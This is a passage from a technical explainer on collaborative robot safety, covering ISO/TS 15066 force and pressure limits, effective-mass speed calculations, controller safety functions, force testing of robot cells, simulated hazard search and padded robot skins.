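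A hand lying on a steel table cannot recoil, so it behaves like a block of infinite mass, and the reduced mass becomes the robot's whole 5.5 kilograms. With the clamping limit of 140 newtons, the permitted speed is 140 / √(5.5 × 75,000), or 0.22 metres per second. The same robot may move more than six times as fast towards a free hand.

The next table repeats both calculations for other parts of the body, with the same robot and a blunt surface.

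| Body region | Clamping force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Mass (kg) | Speed limit, free to recoil (m/s) | Speed limit, unable to move (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.39 | 0.22 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 40 | 2 | 1.32 | 0.34 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 150 | 30 | 3 | 1.24 | 0.37 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
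| Thighs and knees | 220 | 50 | 75 | 0.87 | 0.42 |

These speeds are only as reliable as the force limits used to calculate them. With the impact limit that Behrens and Pliske proposed for the breastbone, 110 newtons instead of 280, the chest speed falls from 0.81 to 0.32 metres per second. However, researchers at Fraunhofer IFF argue that new limits make biomechanical sense only with new stiffness values, and warn that tests combining new limits with old stiffness would give wrong results and could endanger workers. They began a follow-up study to derive the stiffness from the same measurements as the limits.

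The body masses are also open to interpretation. A hand is attached to an arm, and Rustler and colleagues pair the force limit and stiffness for the back of the hand with the 5.6-kilogram mass of an arm. Using 5.6 kilograms instead of the hand's 0.6 lowers the permitted speed for the free hand from 1.39 to 0.61 metres per second.

### Why a sharp tool slows the same arm

To account for the pressure limit, a builder multiplies it by the area of the tool that would touch the person, since force is pressure times area. If the result is lower than the force limit, the builder uses it in the formula instead.

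The standard limits impact pressure on the back of the weaker hand to 380 newtons per square centimetre. A screwdriver tip of half a square centimetre may therefore press with 190 newtons instead of 280, which lowers the speed limit for a free hand from 1.39 to 0.94 metres per second. A metal edge ten millimetres long and one millimetre wide, a tenth of a square centimetre, may press with only 38 newtons, which allows 0.19 metres per second. If the edge could pin the hand to the table, the limit would be 0.03 metres per second, and the arm would take more than half a minute to travel a metre.

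With these figures, the pressure limit governs any contact smaller than about three quarters of a square centimetre, and the force limit governs anything larger. Zanella and colleagues write that doubling the contact area lets the robot move twice as fast. That is right for small areas, but once the force limit applies, a wider pad does not allow more speed. Multiplying the pressure limit by the contact area also overestimates the force allowed for hard tools, because the limits refer to peak pressure and a tool with corners concentrates the load.

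The formula does not apply to blades. The technical specification covers only blunt contact and calls on builders to avoid sharp contact altogether, as Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues explain in *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper named after the specification. Nelson Shea likewise says in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* that a force-limited robot handling a knife is not an acceptable collaborative application and needs proper guarding.

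### How heavy is the robot?

The person's mass and stiffness come from a table, but the builder must calculate the robot's effective mass. The parts of an arm near its base barely move when the tool moves, so only some of the arm's mass contributes to a collision. ISO/TS 15066 estimates the effective mass as half the mass of the moving parts plus the whole payload (the gripper and whatever it holds). This formula gives the Franka arm an effective mass of about 5.5 kilograms in every pose.

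In reality the share changes with the pose and with the direction of the blow. The dynamic definition of effective mass asks how much the tool would accelerate if someone pushed on it with a force of one newton, and divides the force by the acceleration:

effective mass = 1 / (nᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ n)

n is the direction of the push, and J is the Jacobian, a matrix that converts joint speeds into the speed of the tool. M is the inertia matrix, which describes how hard the joints are to accelerate. Both matrices depend on the joint angles. Someone who pushes sideways on the end of a fully stretched arm swings it easily. If they push straight along the arm towards its base, no joint can turn, and the effective mass grows without limit.

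The argument for the half-mass rule is mainly that a builder can apply it before the cell exists, using a few published weights. The dynamic formula needs an accurate inertia matrix, which Benzi and colleagues note is not always available. A wrong model or an unrecorded payload can also make the calculated mass too low. The half-mass rule is supposed to err on the safe side by overestimating the mass. For the Franka arm in one tested direction, Kirschner and colleagues calculated a dynamic mass of 2.9 kilograms, about half the rule's figure. Rustler and colleagues found that the UR10e's dynamic mass was below the rule's value in most poses of their task.

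Even the simple rule can give different effective masses for the same model of robot. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) put the weight of the UR10e's moving parts at about 30 kilograms, which gives an effective mass of 15 kilograms. Kirschner and colleagues used the manufacturer's figures for the individual links and got 10.9 kilograms. For a pinned hand, the higher mass gives a speed limit of 0.13 metres per second and the lower one gives 0.16.

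Critics complain that the rule often makes robots slower than necessary and, more seriously, that its mass value is sometimes too low. Zanella and colleagues point out that the dynamic mass can exceed the rule's value in some poses, so the rule permits too high a speed. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, call the rule incorrect and want builders to use the dynamic mass. In Rustler's task, the dynamic mass exceeded the half-mass value for one part of the arm near the base. The researchers considered this harmless because that part could not realistically push against anything in that position.

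Svarny and colleagues tested the calculation by driving two cobots down onto a force gauge 934 times, with the gauge cushioned to imitate the back of a hand. At the same speed, the force varied by more than 100% across the workspace and was highest close to the base and low down. At 0.3 metres per second, the curve they fitted to the UR10e's readings gives about 450 newtons at a point 0.61 metres out from the base and 0.14 metres up, and about 210 newtons at 0.89 metres out and 0.46 metres up. The standard's formula, with an effective mass of 15 kilograms and a hand that cannot move, gives 318 newtons at both points. A single speed limit for the whole workspace would therefore be too fast at the near point and needlessly slow at the far one.

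The dynamic mass is a more careful estimate than the half-mass rule, but it predicted impact force less accurately in tests by Kirschner and colleagues. They drove the Franka arm onto a force gauge at speeds that should each have produced 280 newtons against a pinned hand. Speeds based on the half-mass rule produced 289 newtons nearer the base and 228 further out, while speeds based on the dynamic mass produced 413 and 347.

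A likely reason is that a robot, unlike a coasting block, has a controller that reacts to contact. Svarny and colleagues think it probably reacts quickly enough to change even the first peak. Changing one safety setting on their KUKA arm lowered the forces by about 5% on average. Manufacturers don't disclose the details of these controllers, so outsiders can't include them in a formula.

Rustler and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion. They drove their UR10e onto a gauge at 0.4 metres per second and measured 98 newtons on average, or about 117 after correcting for a foam pad on the gauge. The formula had predicted 175 newtons with the dynamic mass and 210 with a version of the half-mass rule, and they write that it hugely overestimates the force. Their results only weakly support faster robots, because the arm was covered in a soft skin, and Kirschner and colleagues measured 316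 newtons from the same model of robot at only 0.28 metres per second. The readings also scattered by about 53 newtons either side of the average. If they followed a bell curve, roughly one impact in seven would have exceeded even the 175-newton prediction.

The half-mass rule is thus a reasonable way to choose a first speed for a new cell, but a builder cannot rely on the number from either mass without measuring the force where contact may occur.

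### When the hand cannot move

A larger disagreement concerns brief contact that leaves the person no room to recoil. For example, a robot may come down on a hand resting on a bench, and its controller may make the robot bounce off within a tenth of a second.

The definitions at the front of the technical specification separate quasi-static from transient contact by whether the body part is free to move. ISO counts contact as quasi-static if the body part "can be clamped", however briefly the contact lasts, so a blow to the hand on the bench is quasi-static. Kirschner and colleagues found that a later passage in the same document adds duration to both definitions, so that quasi-static contact also has to last. The blow then fits neither category, because it is too short to be quasi-static and the hand is too confined for it to be transient. They cite a white paper by the testing company TÜV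 Austria that treats contact of up to half a second as transient.

A builder therefore has to settle both the force limit and the mass of the hand. For the 5.5-kilogram robot, the possible answers are as follows, in metres per second:

| | Hand treated as free (0.6 kg) | Hand treated as immovable |
|---|---|---|
| Impact limit, 280 N | 1.39 | 0.44 |
| Clamping limit, 140 N | 0.70 | 0.22 |

Zanella and colleagues argue that the standard's method understates the risk. As they read it, the standard lowers the force limit for clamping but leaves the mass of the body part unchanged, which gives a speed limit of 0.70 metres per second. A pinned hand should instead be modelled as an infinite mass, which lowers the limit to 0.22 metres per second. At 0.70 metres per second, the model predicts a peak force of about 450 newtons on the pinned hand, more than three times the clamping limit. The standard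 already makes a similar adjustment for legs, setting the mass of the thighs, knees and lower legs to that of the whole body because a standing person's legs are not free to recoil.

The standard's method is nearly right for heavy parts of the body. A chest with a mass of 40 kilograms hardly moves during the blow, so the clamping limit gives 0.40 metres per second by the standard's method and 0.38 if the chest cannot move. Treating the body part as immovable in every contact would make speed limits too low, and Zanella and colleagues themselves criticise researchers who do this for slowing robots unnecessarily. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments with sharp objects in which critical skin injuries occurred at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the body part could move than when it could not. Unlike Zanella's group, Kirschner and colleagues find no model for clamping contact in the specification,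 which would leave builders to measure such contacts instead of calculating them.

The safe speed also depends on how the robot reacts to a collision. When Svarny and colleagues drove the UR10e onto their fixed gauge, the controller made it spring back, so it did not keep squeezing the gauge. The KUKA arm stayed in contact and oscillated. Svarny and colleagues suggest that the UR10e might therefore qualify for the 280-newton limit even over a table. That would raise its safe speed from 0.16 to 0.36 metres per second at a point 0.8 metres out and 0.4 metres up.

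The rebound affects which force limit to use, but it doesn't free the hand to move at the moment of peak force. The left-hand column of the table is therefore wrong for any place where a hand could lie between the robot and a hard surface. At 1.39 metres per second, the model predicts a force of nearly 900 newtons. Kirschner and colleagues did not run their hand tests at the corresponding speeds because they expected forces beyond their gauge's 500-newton limit.

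The researchers tested the top right cell, where the hand cannot move and the limit is 280 newtons. Four cobots each struck a gauge at two positions, at speeds slightly lower than the formula allows. Five of the eight readings exceeded 280 newtons, and the highest was 427. For the back, which is softer and heavier, the formula was mostly conservative. The researchers concluded that nobody should use the formula to estimate the force of a brief blow on a pinned hand. Until a builder has measured the actual force, the bottom right figure, 0.22 metres per second, is the sensible starting speed.

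### What the 250-millimetre rule covers

Anyone who works with robots will probably know a simpler number, 250 millimetres per second, or 0.25 metres per second. Thumm and colleagues interpret the 2024 final draft of ISO 10218-2 as allowing a reduced-speed mode in which any contact below that speed counts as safe. They object that heavy robots exceed the force limits at that speed.

The published text appears to use 250 millimetres per second only to define reduced speed, not to cap every collaborative application. In *Reduced-speed in collaborative mode*, a thread on Universal Robots' user forum, a builder quotes clause 5.5.6.1 of the 2025 edition, which describes reduced speed as a safety function in which "the speed of accessible moving parts shall be no greater than 250mm/s", and asks whether the cap is universal. Another user replies that the clause only defines reduced speed for those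 who choose it as a protective measure. A third reports running a padded palletising gripper at 650 millimetres per second after a safety engineer checked the collision forces with a gauge. Forum users are not the standards committee, but their reading fits the other evidence. Mitsubishi Electric gives slowing down where the robot may come close to an operator as an example of an optional safety function. In Part 1, ISO puts speed limit monitoring and power and force limiting in separate clauses.

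Reduced speed also has an older use in manual operation, when a worker stands near the arm and moves it with a handheld control to teach it positions. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two product specialists at the automation company, explains that the revision requires safe monitoring of the speed in this mode on Class II robots. The low speed protects the worker by giving them time to notice a mistake and let go of the control, rather than by limiting how hard the arm may strike.

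Under this formula, a single speed would be a poor contact limit. At 0.25 metres per second, a blunt robot of any weight hits a free hand with at most 53 newtons, less than a fifth of the impact limit. But that speed is too high for a pinned hand unless the robot's effective mass is below 4.2 kilograms. The 5.5-kilogram robot would press with about 160 newtons, against a clamping limit of 140, and the 10.9-kilogram UR10e with about 225. A builder who sets this speed on a robot that works over a bench therefore still has to check the force on a hand trapped underneath.

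## What enforces the limits, and how is a robot cell tested against them?

Safety functions in the arm's controller keep the arm to the safe speed the builder has worked out, even when the task program commands a higher one. The builder then has to check, usually by driving the arm into a measuring device, that the settings keep real contacts below the force and pressure limits.

### Limits inside the arm

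Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, last updated in May 2026, lists the limits a builder can set on the company's arms. They cover the angle and speed of each joint, the speed and force of the tool and the elbow, and the momentum and power of the whole arm. If the arm exceeds a limit or the controller detects a fault, the controller stops the arm and cuts power to its motors, either immediately or after braking.

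The speed limit and the force limit protect people at different moments of a contact. Universal Robots' *Configurable Safety Functions* describes the force limit as a cap on the force in clamping situations. The force limit does little to reduce the initial impact, which the speed and momentum limits have to keep small. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers, explains that a force monitor takes time to react and normally needs a monitored speed alongside it. A low force limit combined with a high speed protects a trapped hand from prolonged squeezing but not from the impact.

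The builder can also draw up to eight virtual planes in the space around the arm. At the gearbox bench, one plane could run along the front edge so that the tool never reaches past it, and another could keep the tool below head height. A plane can apply to both the tool and the elbow or to the tool alone, in which case the elbow may still swing across it.

The controller slows the arm as it approaches a plane, because an arm that began to brake only on reaching the plane would overshoot it. The limits on stopping time and stopping distance also restrict the arm's speed before it has to stop. For example, an arm that brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared needs 0.2 metres to stop from 1 metre per second. If the builder allows only 0.1 metres, the arm may move at no more than √(2 × 2.5 × 0.1), or about 0.71 metres per second.

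These functions monitor only certain points. The speed limit applies at the elbow, the flange where the tool attaches, and the centre of each tool position the user has defined. If the gripper holds a long cover by one end and the wrist turns, the far end can move faster than any monitored point.

### Why a faulty program cannot exceed them

The safety functions run separately from the task program, so a bug can make the program request a dangerous speed but cannot change the limit. This protection depends on how reliable the monitor is. On Universal Robots' arms, the safety functions meet performance level d, the second-highest, with a "category 3" design. Two independent channels check each other, so a single fault cannot disable the function. If one channel reads half a metre per second and the other reads zero, the arm should stop because they disagree.

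According to product specialists at KEBA, one way to meet the new edition's minimum is to show a probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. At that limit, there would be about one failure in 258 years of continuous running, or about four a year among a thousand arms running continuously. A dangerous failure means that the safety function would not work when needed. Somebody gets hurt only if the arm also misbehaves while a person is within reach.

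The figure covers equipment faults but not configuration mistakes. If an integrator types 1,000 millimetres per second instead of 100, both channels will enforce the wrong limit. DGUV's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022) reports that earlier studies found many applications exceeding the contact limits unnecessarily because somebody had set the safety parameters incorrectly.

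The 2011 edition required level d and category 3 for safety-related control functions in general. According to Umbreit's article for IBF Solutions, the new edition of Part 2 instead lists almost every conceivable safety function and gives each a default level. The default is d for reduced speed and for a protective stop, which a scanner or light curtain triggers. The default for an emergency stop is only c, probably because somebody has to reach the button and a builder should not rely on it as the main protection. Designers may depart from a default if they do a more comprehensive risk assessment and document it.

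### Who sets the numbers and who may change them

The arm's manufacturer provides the safety functions, and the integrator chooses their limits after the risk assessment. Universal Robots says that nobody can disable the "fundamental collaborative safety" of its arms, but that users can configure, deactivate or mute certain functions as far as the standards permit.

Someone has to be able to change the limits, because a new part or program can require different ones. The 2017 DGUV guide therefore calls for a lockable mode switch or an access code, and for an enabling switch that the person changing the limits has to hold. It also states that nobody should be able to deselect or alter a limit in a way that creates a hazard.

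Under the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which will soon apply, manufacturers must set the limits of the safety functions in their risk assessment, and neither operators nor the machine itself may change settings in ways that could create a hazard. The machine must collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not, and be able to keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload. The log serves only to demonstrate conformity to a national authority that gives reasons for its request, so it is more useful to an inspector after an accident than to a worker who wants to know what changed overnight.

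### What the 2025 edition added

Universal Robots counts 15 explicitly defined safety functions in the new Part 1, up from four in 2011. Nelson Shea counts more, probably by grouping related functions differently. IDEC, a maker of industrial safety switches, notes that the annex setting their performance requirements is binding.

Several additions close gaps through which a cell could become more dangerous without anyone touching a limit:

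- The payload's mass and centre of gravity become safety parameters. A heavier part makes the arm hit harder at the same speed.
- Only one source may command the arm at a time, and a safety function has to enforce this. A worker who is teaching the arm a movement with the handheld control is then safe from a command sent over the network.
- The handheld control needs a three-position switch, which was optional for force-limited cobots. The arm moves only while the worker holds the switch halfway, so both letting go in surprise and clenching in panic will stop it.
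- A restart requires a safety-rated interlock.

Someone who gains access to the controller could change any limit stored as data. To address this, the cybersecurity clause requires manufacturers to assess whether a cyber threat could create a safety risk and, if so, to provide measures that keep unauthorised people out of the hardware, software and configuration data.

Most of the changes in the 2025 edition will reach factories slowly. Universal Robots' current arms are certified under the 2011 edition, and the company aims to certify its range under the new one by January 2027. Owners of compatible older arms can install the new software and use the new functions, but that does not make the arms compliant with the 2025 edition.

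### Measuring a contact

The test starts with a list of places where the arm might touch someone. DGUV's 2017 guide suggests considering workers who reach in by reflex, lean over to watch, clear a fault or grab a falling part, as well as those the arm bumps. The layout should rule out contact with the head, and any remaining clamping should involve only the arms and hands. According to the guide, a well-planned cell may have only a few contacts left to measure.

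At each place, the tester mounts a force sensor on a spring, with a pad on top and usually a pressure-sensitive film. The spring imitates how much the body part gives way. DGUV specifies a spring stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre for the hand, 10 for the abdomen and 150 for the forehead. The hand's pad is firm and 7 millimetres thick, while the abdomen's is soft and 21 millimetres thick. The commercial device described in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) starts recording when the force reaches 20 newtons, then takes 1,000 readings a second for five seconds.

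The arm runs its programmed movement into the device, producing a curve of force against time. In a clamping contact, the force typically peaks sharply, then settles to a steady squeeze. The tester compares the peak with the impact limit and the steady force with the clamping limit. For the hand, these limits are 280 and 140 newtons. Suppose the arm comes down where a hand might rest on the bench. If the force peaks at 230 newtons and settles at 90, the arm passes the force test, but if it settles at 150, the arm fails. The pressure readings must also be within their limits.

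When a contact fails the test, the integrator lowers the force setting or the monitored speed and measures again. If the pressure is still too high, the tool needs padding or a larger contact surface.

DGUV also requires that a limit count in the test only if it is a safety function. If the task program moves the arm slowly at the test point, the tester must disable that slowdown or assume the worst speed that the safety functions allow. The measurement then shows what the arm can do, regardless of the current program.

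A fixed device reads too high for a free impact because it cannot recoil. In the two-block model from the previous section, the force on a free body part is the fixed reading multiplied by √(m_H / (m_R + m_H)), where m_H is the mass of the body part and m_R the effective mass of the robot. For a 0.6-kilogram hand and a robot with an effective mass of 5.5 kilograms, the factor is 0.31, so a fixed reading of 400 newtons corresponds to about 125 on a free hand. For a 40-kilogram chest, the factor is 0.94, so the fixed reading is nearly right. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications — Test methods for measuring forces and pressures* (2023) provides both a device with a moving part and a conversion for fixed devices.

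### How well the device stands in for a body

The measuring device's spring and pad only roughly imitate a forearm, so the 2022 DGUV guide converts limits between body and device by matching energy. If the robot detects contact at force F_D, a body part of stiffness k may absorb the energy (F² − F_D²) / (2k) between detection and its limit F. The equivalent limit on the device is the reading at which it has absorbed the same energy since detection. For example, a body part might have a stiffness of 30 newtons per millimetre and a limit of 150 newtons, and the robot might detect contact at 50 newtons. A spring of 75 newtons per millimetre with its pad behaves like a single spring of about 48 newtons per millimetre, so the equivalent reading is √(50² + (48/30) × (150² − 50²)), or about 186 newtons. Using the unconverted limit of 150 newtons would fail some acceptable contacts on this device,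 and would pass some excessive ones on a device softer than the body part.

The insurers' worked example, based on the newer Fraunhofer measurements, gives limits of 250 newtons and 205 newtons per square centimetre for the back of the hand. The standard allows 280 newtons and 380 newtons per square centimetre, so an integrator who follows the conversion table uses a much stricter pressure limit.

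DGUV has also changed its advice on springs. In 2017 it reported that swapping springs made little difference and that the 75-newton spring might be enough if the layout kept the head and neck out of reach. Its 2022 guide recommends measuring at least twice, once with a hard device and once with a soft one, because the conversion ignores how the robot's controller reacts to contact. The later advice is safer, given how much controllers changed the measured forces in the experiments by Svarny and Kirschner.

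Repeated readings also vary. Rustler and colleagues attribute the wide scatter in their 60 impacts partly to the measuring device, which the arm has to strike in the middle and along the line of the spring. This scatter matters because a tester may take only three readings per contact. Suppose a contact averages 120 newtons against a limit of 140, and the readings follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation of 44 newtons. About one impact in three would exceed the limit, but all three test readings would fall below it 31% of the time.

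### One contact, five assessments

The conflicting definitions in ISO/TS 15066 make it hard for even a careful tester to decide which limit applies when a robot strikes a pinned hand and immediately bounces off. Kirschner and colleagues worked out five ways to assess that contact and applied them to four arms: a Franka, a UR10e, a KUKA iiwa 14 and a Techman TM5. For the assessments that rely on the formula, they calculated a permitted speed, then measured the force at that speed at two points, one near the centre of the workspace and one 10 to 20 centimetres further out.

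| Reading | Force limit (N) | How the builder finds the speed | Franka (m/s) | UR10e (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280 | Formula, hand free to move | 1.29 | 1.25 |
| B1 | 280 | Formula, hand immovable, half-mass rule | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| B2 | 280 | Formula, hand immovable, dynamic mass | 0.55 | not tested |
| C | 140 | Measurement only | – | – |
| D | 280 | Measurement only | – | – |

With the same robot, hand and bench, the UR10e's permitted speed differs by a factor of more than four between the first two readings. The hand tests in the previous section covered B1 and B2, and both let some contacts exceed the limit. The highest force came from the Techman arm under B1. The researchers had found no figure for the mass of its moving parts, so they used the weight of the whole robot, which should have made the formula overestimate the force.

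The paper's more reassuring result, that the formula is mostly too cautious for the back, is doubtful. With the paper's mass and stiffness values for the back, reading A allows the KUKA arm to move at 0.93 metres per second and the Techman at 0.75, but the paper gives test speeds of only 0.55 and 0.46. Either the table contains a mistake or the arms ran too slowly for a fair test. Even at those speeds, both arms exceeded the 420-newton limit near the centre, reaching 444 and 443 newtons.

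That leaves readings C and D, which differ only in the limit. DGUV's test procedure in effect combines them by allowing the first force peak on a trapped hand to reach the impact limit and holding the lasting force to the clamping limit. An integrator who follows it has a clear rule, but nobody has shown that a pinned hand tolerates a brief blow as well as a free hand does.

The researchers needed about 52 minutes for each position: half an hour to prepare it and the rest for about six attempts to find the fastest speed that passed. At that rate, testing three contact points for two body parts takes about 5.2 hours, before any pressure measurements. DGUV asks for new measurements after a program change or a rebuild, and for yearly inspections because worn joints and brakes can also change the forces. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that repeating the measurements makes frequently changing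 cells uneconomical. The time required also gives factories a reason to decide that a small change doesn't need new measurements.

### Searching for contacts nobody listed

Even accurate measurements cover only the contacts on the tester's list. The ISO test specification does not include a method for identifying contact hazards, and it leaves out friction and shearing. If a worker reaches around a guard in a way the integrator did not foresee, nobody will have measured the force of a contact there.

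Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, tried to find hazardous contacts by putting a simulated worker into a model of the cell and rewarding it for causing them. The worker could combine six ways of walking with six ways of holding its upper body, and the program checked at each step whether the worker's arm could reach the robot. A run counted as a hazard if the worker touched the robot while the robot was moving fast enough to exceed the force limit for that body part.

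Each attempt was a sequence of eight 0.2-second actions, and about 2.8 trillion such sequences are possible. The researchers therefore used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences, scores them and focuses further attempts on the promising ones. Attempts that ended close to a dangerous collision lost fewer points than those that ended far from the robot. For comparison, a second version chose its actions at random.

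The team tested both versions on six simulated cells, each with a deliberate flaw. People outside the project designed the cells, so that the flaws would not be too easy for the method to find. Both versions ran ten times per cell, with up to 320 attempts in each run.

| Flaw in the cell | Average attempts, tree search | Average attempts, random | Runs that missed it, tree search | Runs that missed it, random |
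|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed opening too close to the robot's path | 16 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor mat too narrow, so a worker can walk round it | 132 | 203 | 1 | 4 |
| Speed safe for arms, but the head is in reach | 83 | 116 | 0 | 1 |
| Arm cannot stop in time after a worker crosses a light curtain | 15 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Scanner stops one robot while its neighbour keeps running | 69 | 174 | 0 | 2 |
| Speed limit ignores the weight of the workpiece | 25 | 71 | 0 | 0 |

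In the third and sixth cells, the robot obeyed its speed limit but was still hazardous because the limit suited a different body part or an empty gripper. Both cells would have passed a test that checked only the safety function.

The tree search missed one hazard in 60 runs, and the random version missed seven. In the run with the tree search's miss, it kept returning to a collision that scored well but stayed below the force limit, and it did not find a worse one nearby. The random version's success suggests that most of these flaws were not hard to find. The simulated worker could not climb, fetch a tool or press a button, and each attempt lasted only 1.6 seconds. A person also has to review every result, because some simulated collisions could not realistically happen.

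Later work gave the simulated worker a wider range of behavior. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021) starts with sequences of actions that a worker could perform, simulates them at normal settings, and then adjusts details of the movements in the riskiest sequences to make them more dangerous. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022) first uses a simplified formal model to find chains of events that lead to an unsafe state, then simulates them in detail. One of its two test cells included a button that let the worker override the safeguard, a flaw the researchers considered unlikely in a real system.

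Huck and colleagues stress that their search can find a hazard but can't show that a cell has none. A detailed simulation has too many possible sequences to check, while a formal model can cover every sequence only by leaving out details that may matter. An integrator therefore still needs the ordinary risk assessment even if the search finds no hazards. The method is most useful early, when moving a fence or widening a mat costs little.

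## How much speed and output do the limits cost?

A robot cell that passes its force tests may still be too slow to be worth building. To make the cell safe, its owner can accept a slower arm, give up floor space, or buy extra equipment such as sensors and padding. The limits account for only part of what the owner gives up. Much of the rest comes from uncertainty about future contacts, such as which part of the body the arm will hit and whether that part can move away.

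### Speed lost on a Franka arm

Zanella and colleagues calculated how much each gap in knowledge reduces the permitted speed of a Franka arm with no tool attached. They placed the end of the arm, pointing straight down, at points on a 5-centimetre grid across its workspace and worked out its effective mass in 20 directions at each point. They then used the speed formula and the standard's limits to find the average permitted speed for each body region.

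The paper's most generous case assumes that the builder knows which body part the arm would hit and that this body part can recoil, and uses the dynamic mass for the arm's actual pose. The other cases assume the builder knows less. The table converts the percentages into metres per second.

| Body region | Free to recoil, dynamic mass | Free to recoil, half-mass rule | Clamping possible, dynamic mass | Clamping possible, half-mass rule |
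|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Chest | 1.55 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 1.68 | 1.24 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Hands and fingers | 2.21 | 1.99 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Thighs and knees | 1.54 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Lower legs | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

The arm has to slow down far more where it could clamp a hand than where it could clamp a chest. Clamping halves the force limit for both. A 40-kilogram chest hardly recoils even when free, so the arm keeps about half its speed. Clamping also stops a hand from recoiling, so the arm keeps only about a quarter. The half-mass rule reduces the arm's speed by 43% for the chest but only 10% for the hand, because the hand is so light that its own mass largely determines the force of a free collision.

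If the builder doesn't know which body part the arm might hit, every contact must be treated as contact with the face. The half-mass rule then allows 0.15 metres per second everywhere if clamping is impossible and 0.10 if it is possible. Zanella and colleagues tabulate these speeds as percentages of the highest allowed speed. Their caption calls the percentages reductions, but they are the share of speed that remains, so the 5% for hands means a 95% loss. They conclude that a robot that could recognise contact with a less sensitive region, and rule out clamping, could move more than ten times faster.

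The conclusion is more reliable than some of the figures behind it. With the half-mass rule and a free hand, their table implies 1.99 metres per second, but the standard's values for the hand give 1.39. Their hand speeds therefore look about 40% too high, though their figures for the arms and thighs match the standard's. The speeds based on dynamic mass are also doubtful as targets for a real cell, because the Franka arm went well over the force limit at speeds chosen that way in tests by Kirschner and colleagues. A comparison that uses only the half-mass rule is more reliable. It gives 0.88 metres per second for a free chest and 0.10 for an unknown body part that might be clamped, so the free-chest speed is still nearly nine times as high.

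Zanella and colleagues write that companies without a system for tracking people typically have to assume that the robot could hit someone's face. That assumption limits the arm to 0.10 metres per second. A builder can often avoid it without tracking people, by using the layout and a virtual plane to keep the arm below head height. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), a comparison of the old and new standards, the 2025 edition calls for a specific risk assessment of contact with the face and head.

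### What a padded skin adds

A soft cover lets an arm move faster under the same force limit, because the cover absorbs part of the impact. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* reports more than 2,000 collisions with and without AIRSKIN, a commercial cover made of air-filled pads. Pressing a pad raises the air pressure inside it, which triggers a stop signal. The researchers used a UR10e, a KUKA iiwa and a KUKA Cybertech, a conventional industrial arm weighing about 255 kilograms. They compared a bare arm, an arm with the skin only as padding, and an arm with the skin also wired to stop the arm. The arms struck a fixed gauge to imitate clamping and a gauge on a 5.3-kilogram slide to imitate a body part that can recoil.

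In the free collisions, padding alone cut the peak force by about 40% on the UR10e and slightly more on the two KUKA arms. Wiring the skin to the controller made no further difference. Against the fixed gauge, padding alone cut the UR10e's peak force by only 6%, and wiring the skin to the ordinary protective stop cut it by 10%. Wiring it to the emergency stop, which brakes the arm differently, cut the force by 56%.

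The researchers then looked for the highest speed at which the UR10e stayed within the force limits for a hand. These are their results for three positions against the fixed gauge, with the arm on its least restrictive safety preset:

| Basis for the speed | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Standard's formula, clamping limit of 140 N | 0.13 |
| Standard's formula, impact limit of 280 N | 0.26 |
| Measured, bare arm | below 0.2 to 0.3 |
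| Measured, skin wired to the protective stop | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Measured, skin wired to the emergency stop | 0.45 to 0.5 |

The researchers emphasise that the skin allows almost four times the speed the standard prescribes, 0.5 metres per second instead of 0.13. About half of that gain comes from the choice of limit. The measured contacts could reach 280 newtons in the first half second and had to stay below 140 only afterwards, whereas the 0.13 figure applies the 140-newton limit to the whole contact. With a 280-newton limit, the standard's formula allows 0.26 metres per second, so the skin slightly less than doubles the speed. The almost fourfold gain also relies on the unproven assumption that the impact limit suits a pinned hand.

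The researchers call the standard's estimates coarse and conservative, especially for free impacts. For pinned contacts, however, their data show that the formula can allow speeds that are too high. It allows 0.26 metres per second, but at one position the bare arm's force exceeded 280 newtons at 0.2 metres per second, the slowest speed they tested.

They also propose a way to include padding in the formula by adding the energy the pad can store to the energy the body part can store:

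½ μv² = F² / (2k) + ½ k_s d²

Here k_s is the stiffness of the pad and d is how far the pad compresses before it is flat. At 140 newtons, a hand stores about 0.13 joules. A pad with a stiffness of 3 newtons per millimetre that compresses by 16 millimetres stores another 0.38 joules. If the hand is pinned and the robot arm has an effective mass of 15 kilograms, the total of 0.51 joules allows a speed of 0.26 metres per second, twice the limit without the pad.

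The skin costs 9,000 to 16,000 euros, depending on the robot. Over its guaranteed ten-year life, that is 900 to 1,600 euros a year before installation, so a modest rise in output could pay for it. But the experiments measured safe speeds, not output. Two of the researchers work for Blue Danube Robotics, which makes the skin, though they have published the data for others to check.

Few companies seem to use such skins. Fraunhofer IPA's *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025) reports a survey of 203 industry experts across Europe. More than 40% said they used measures such as laser scanners, light curtains and limits on the robot's workspace. Fewer than 5% mentioned robot skins or ultrasonic sensors.

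### Paying in floor space

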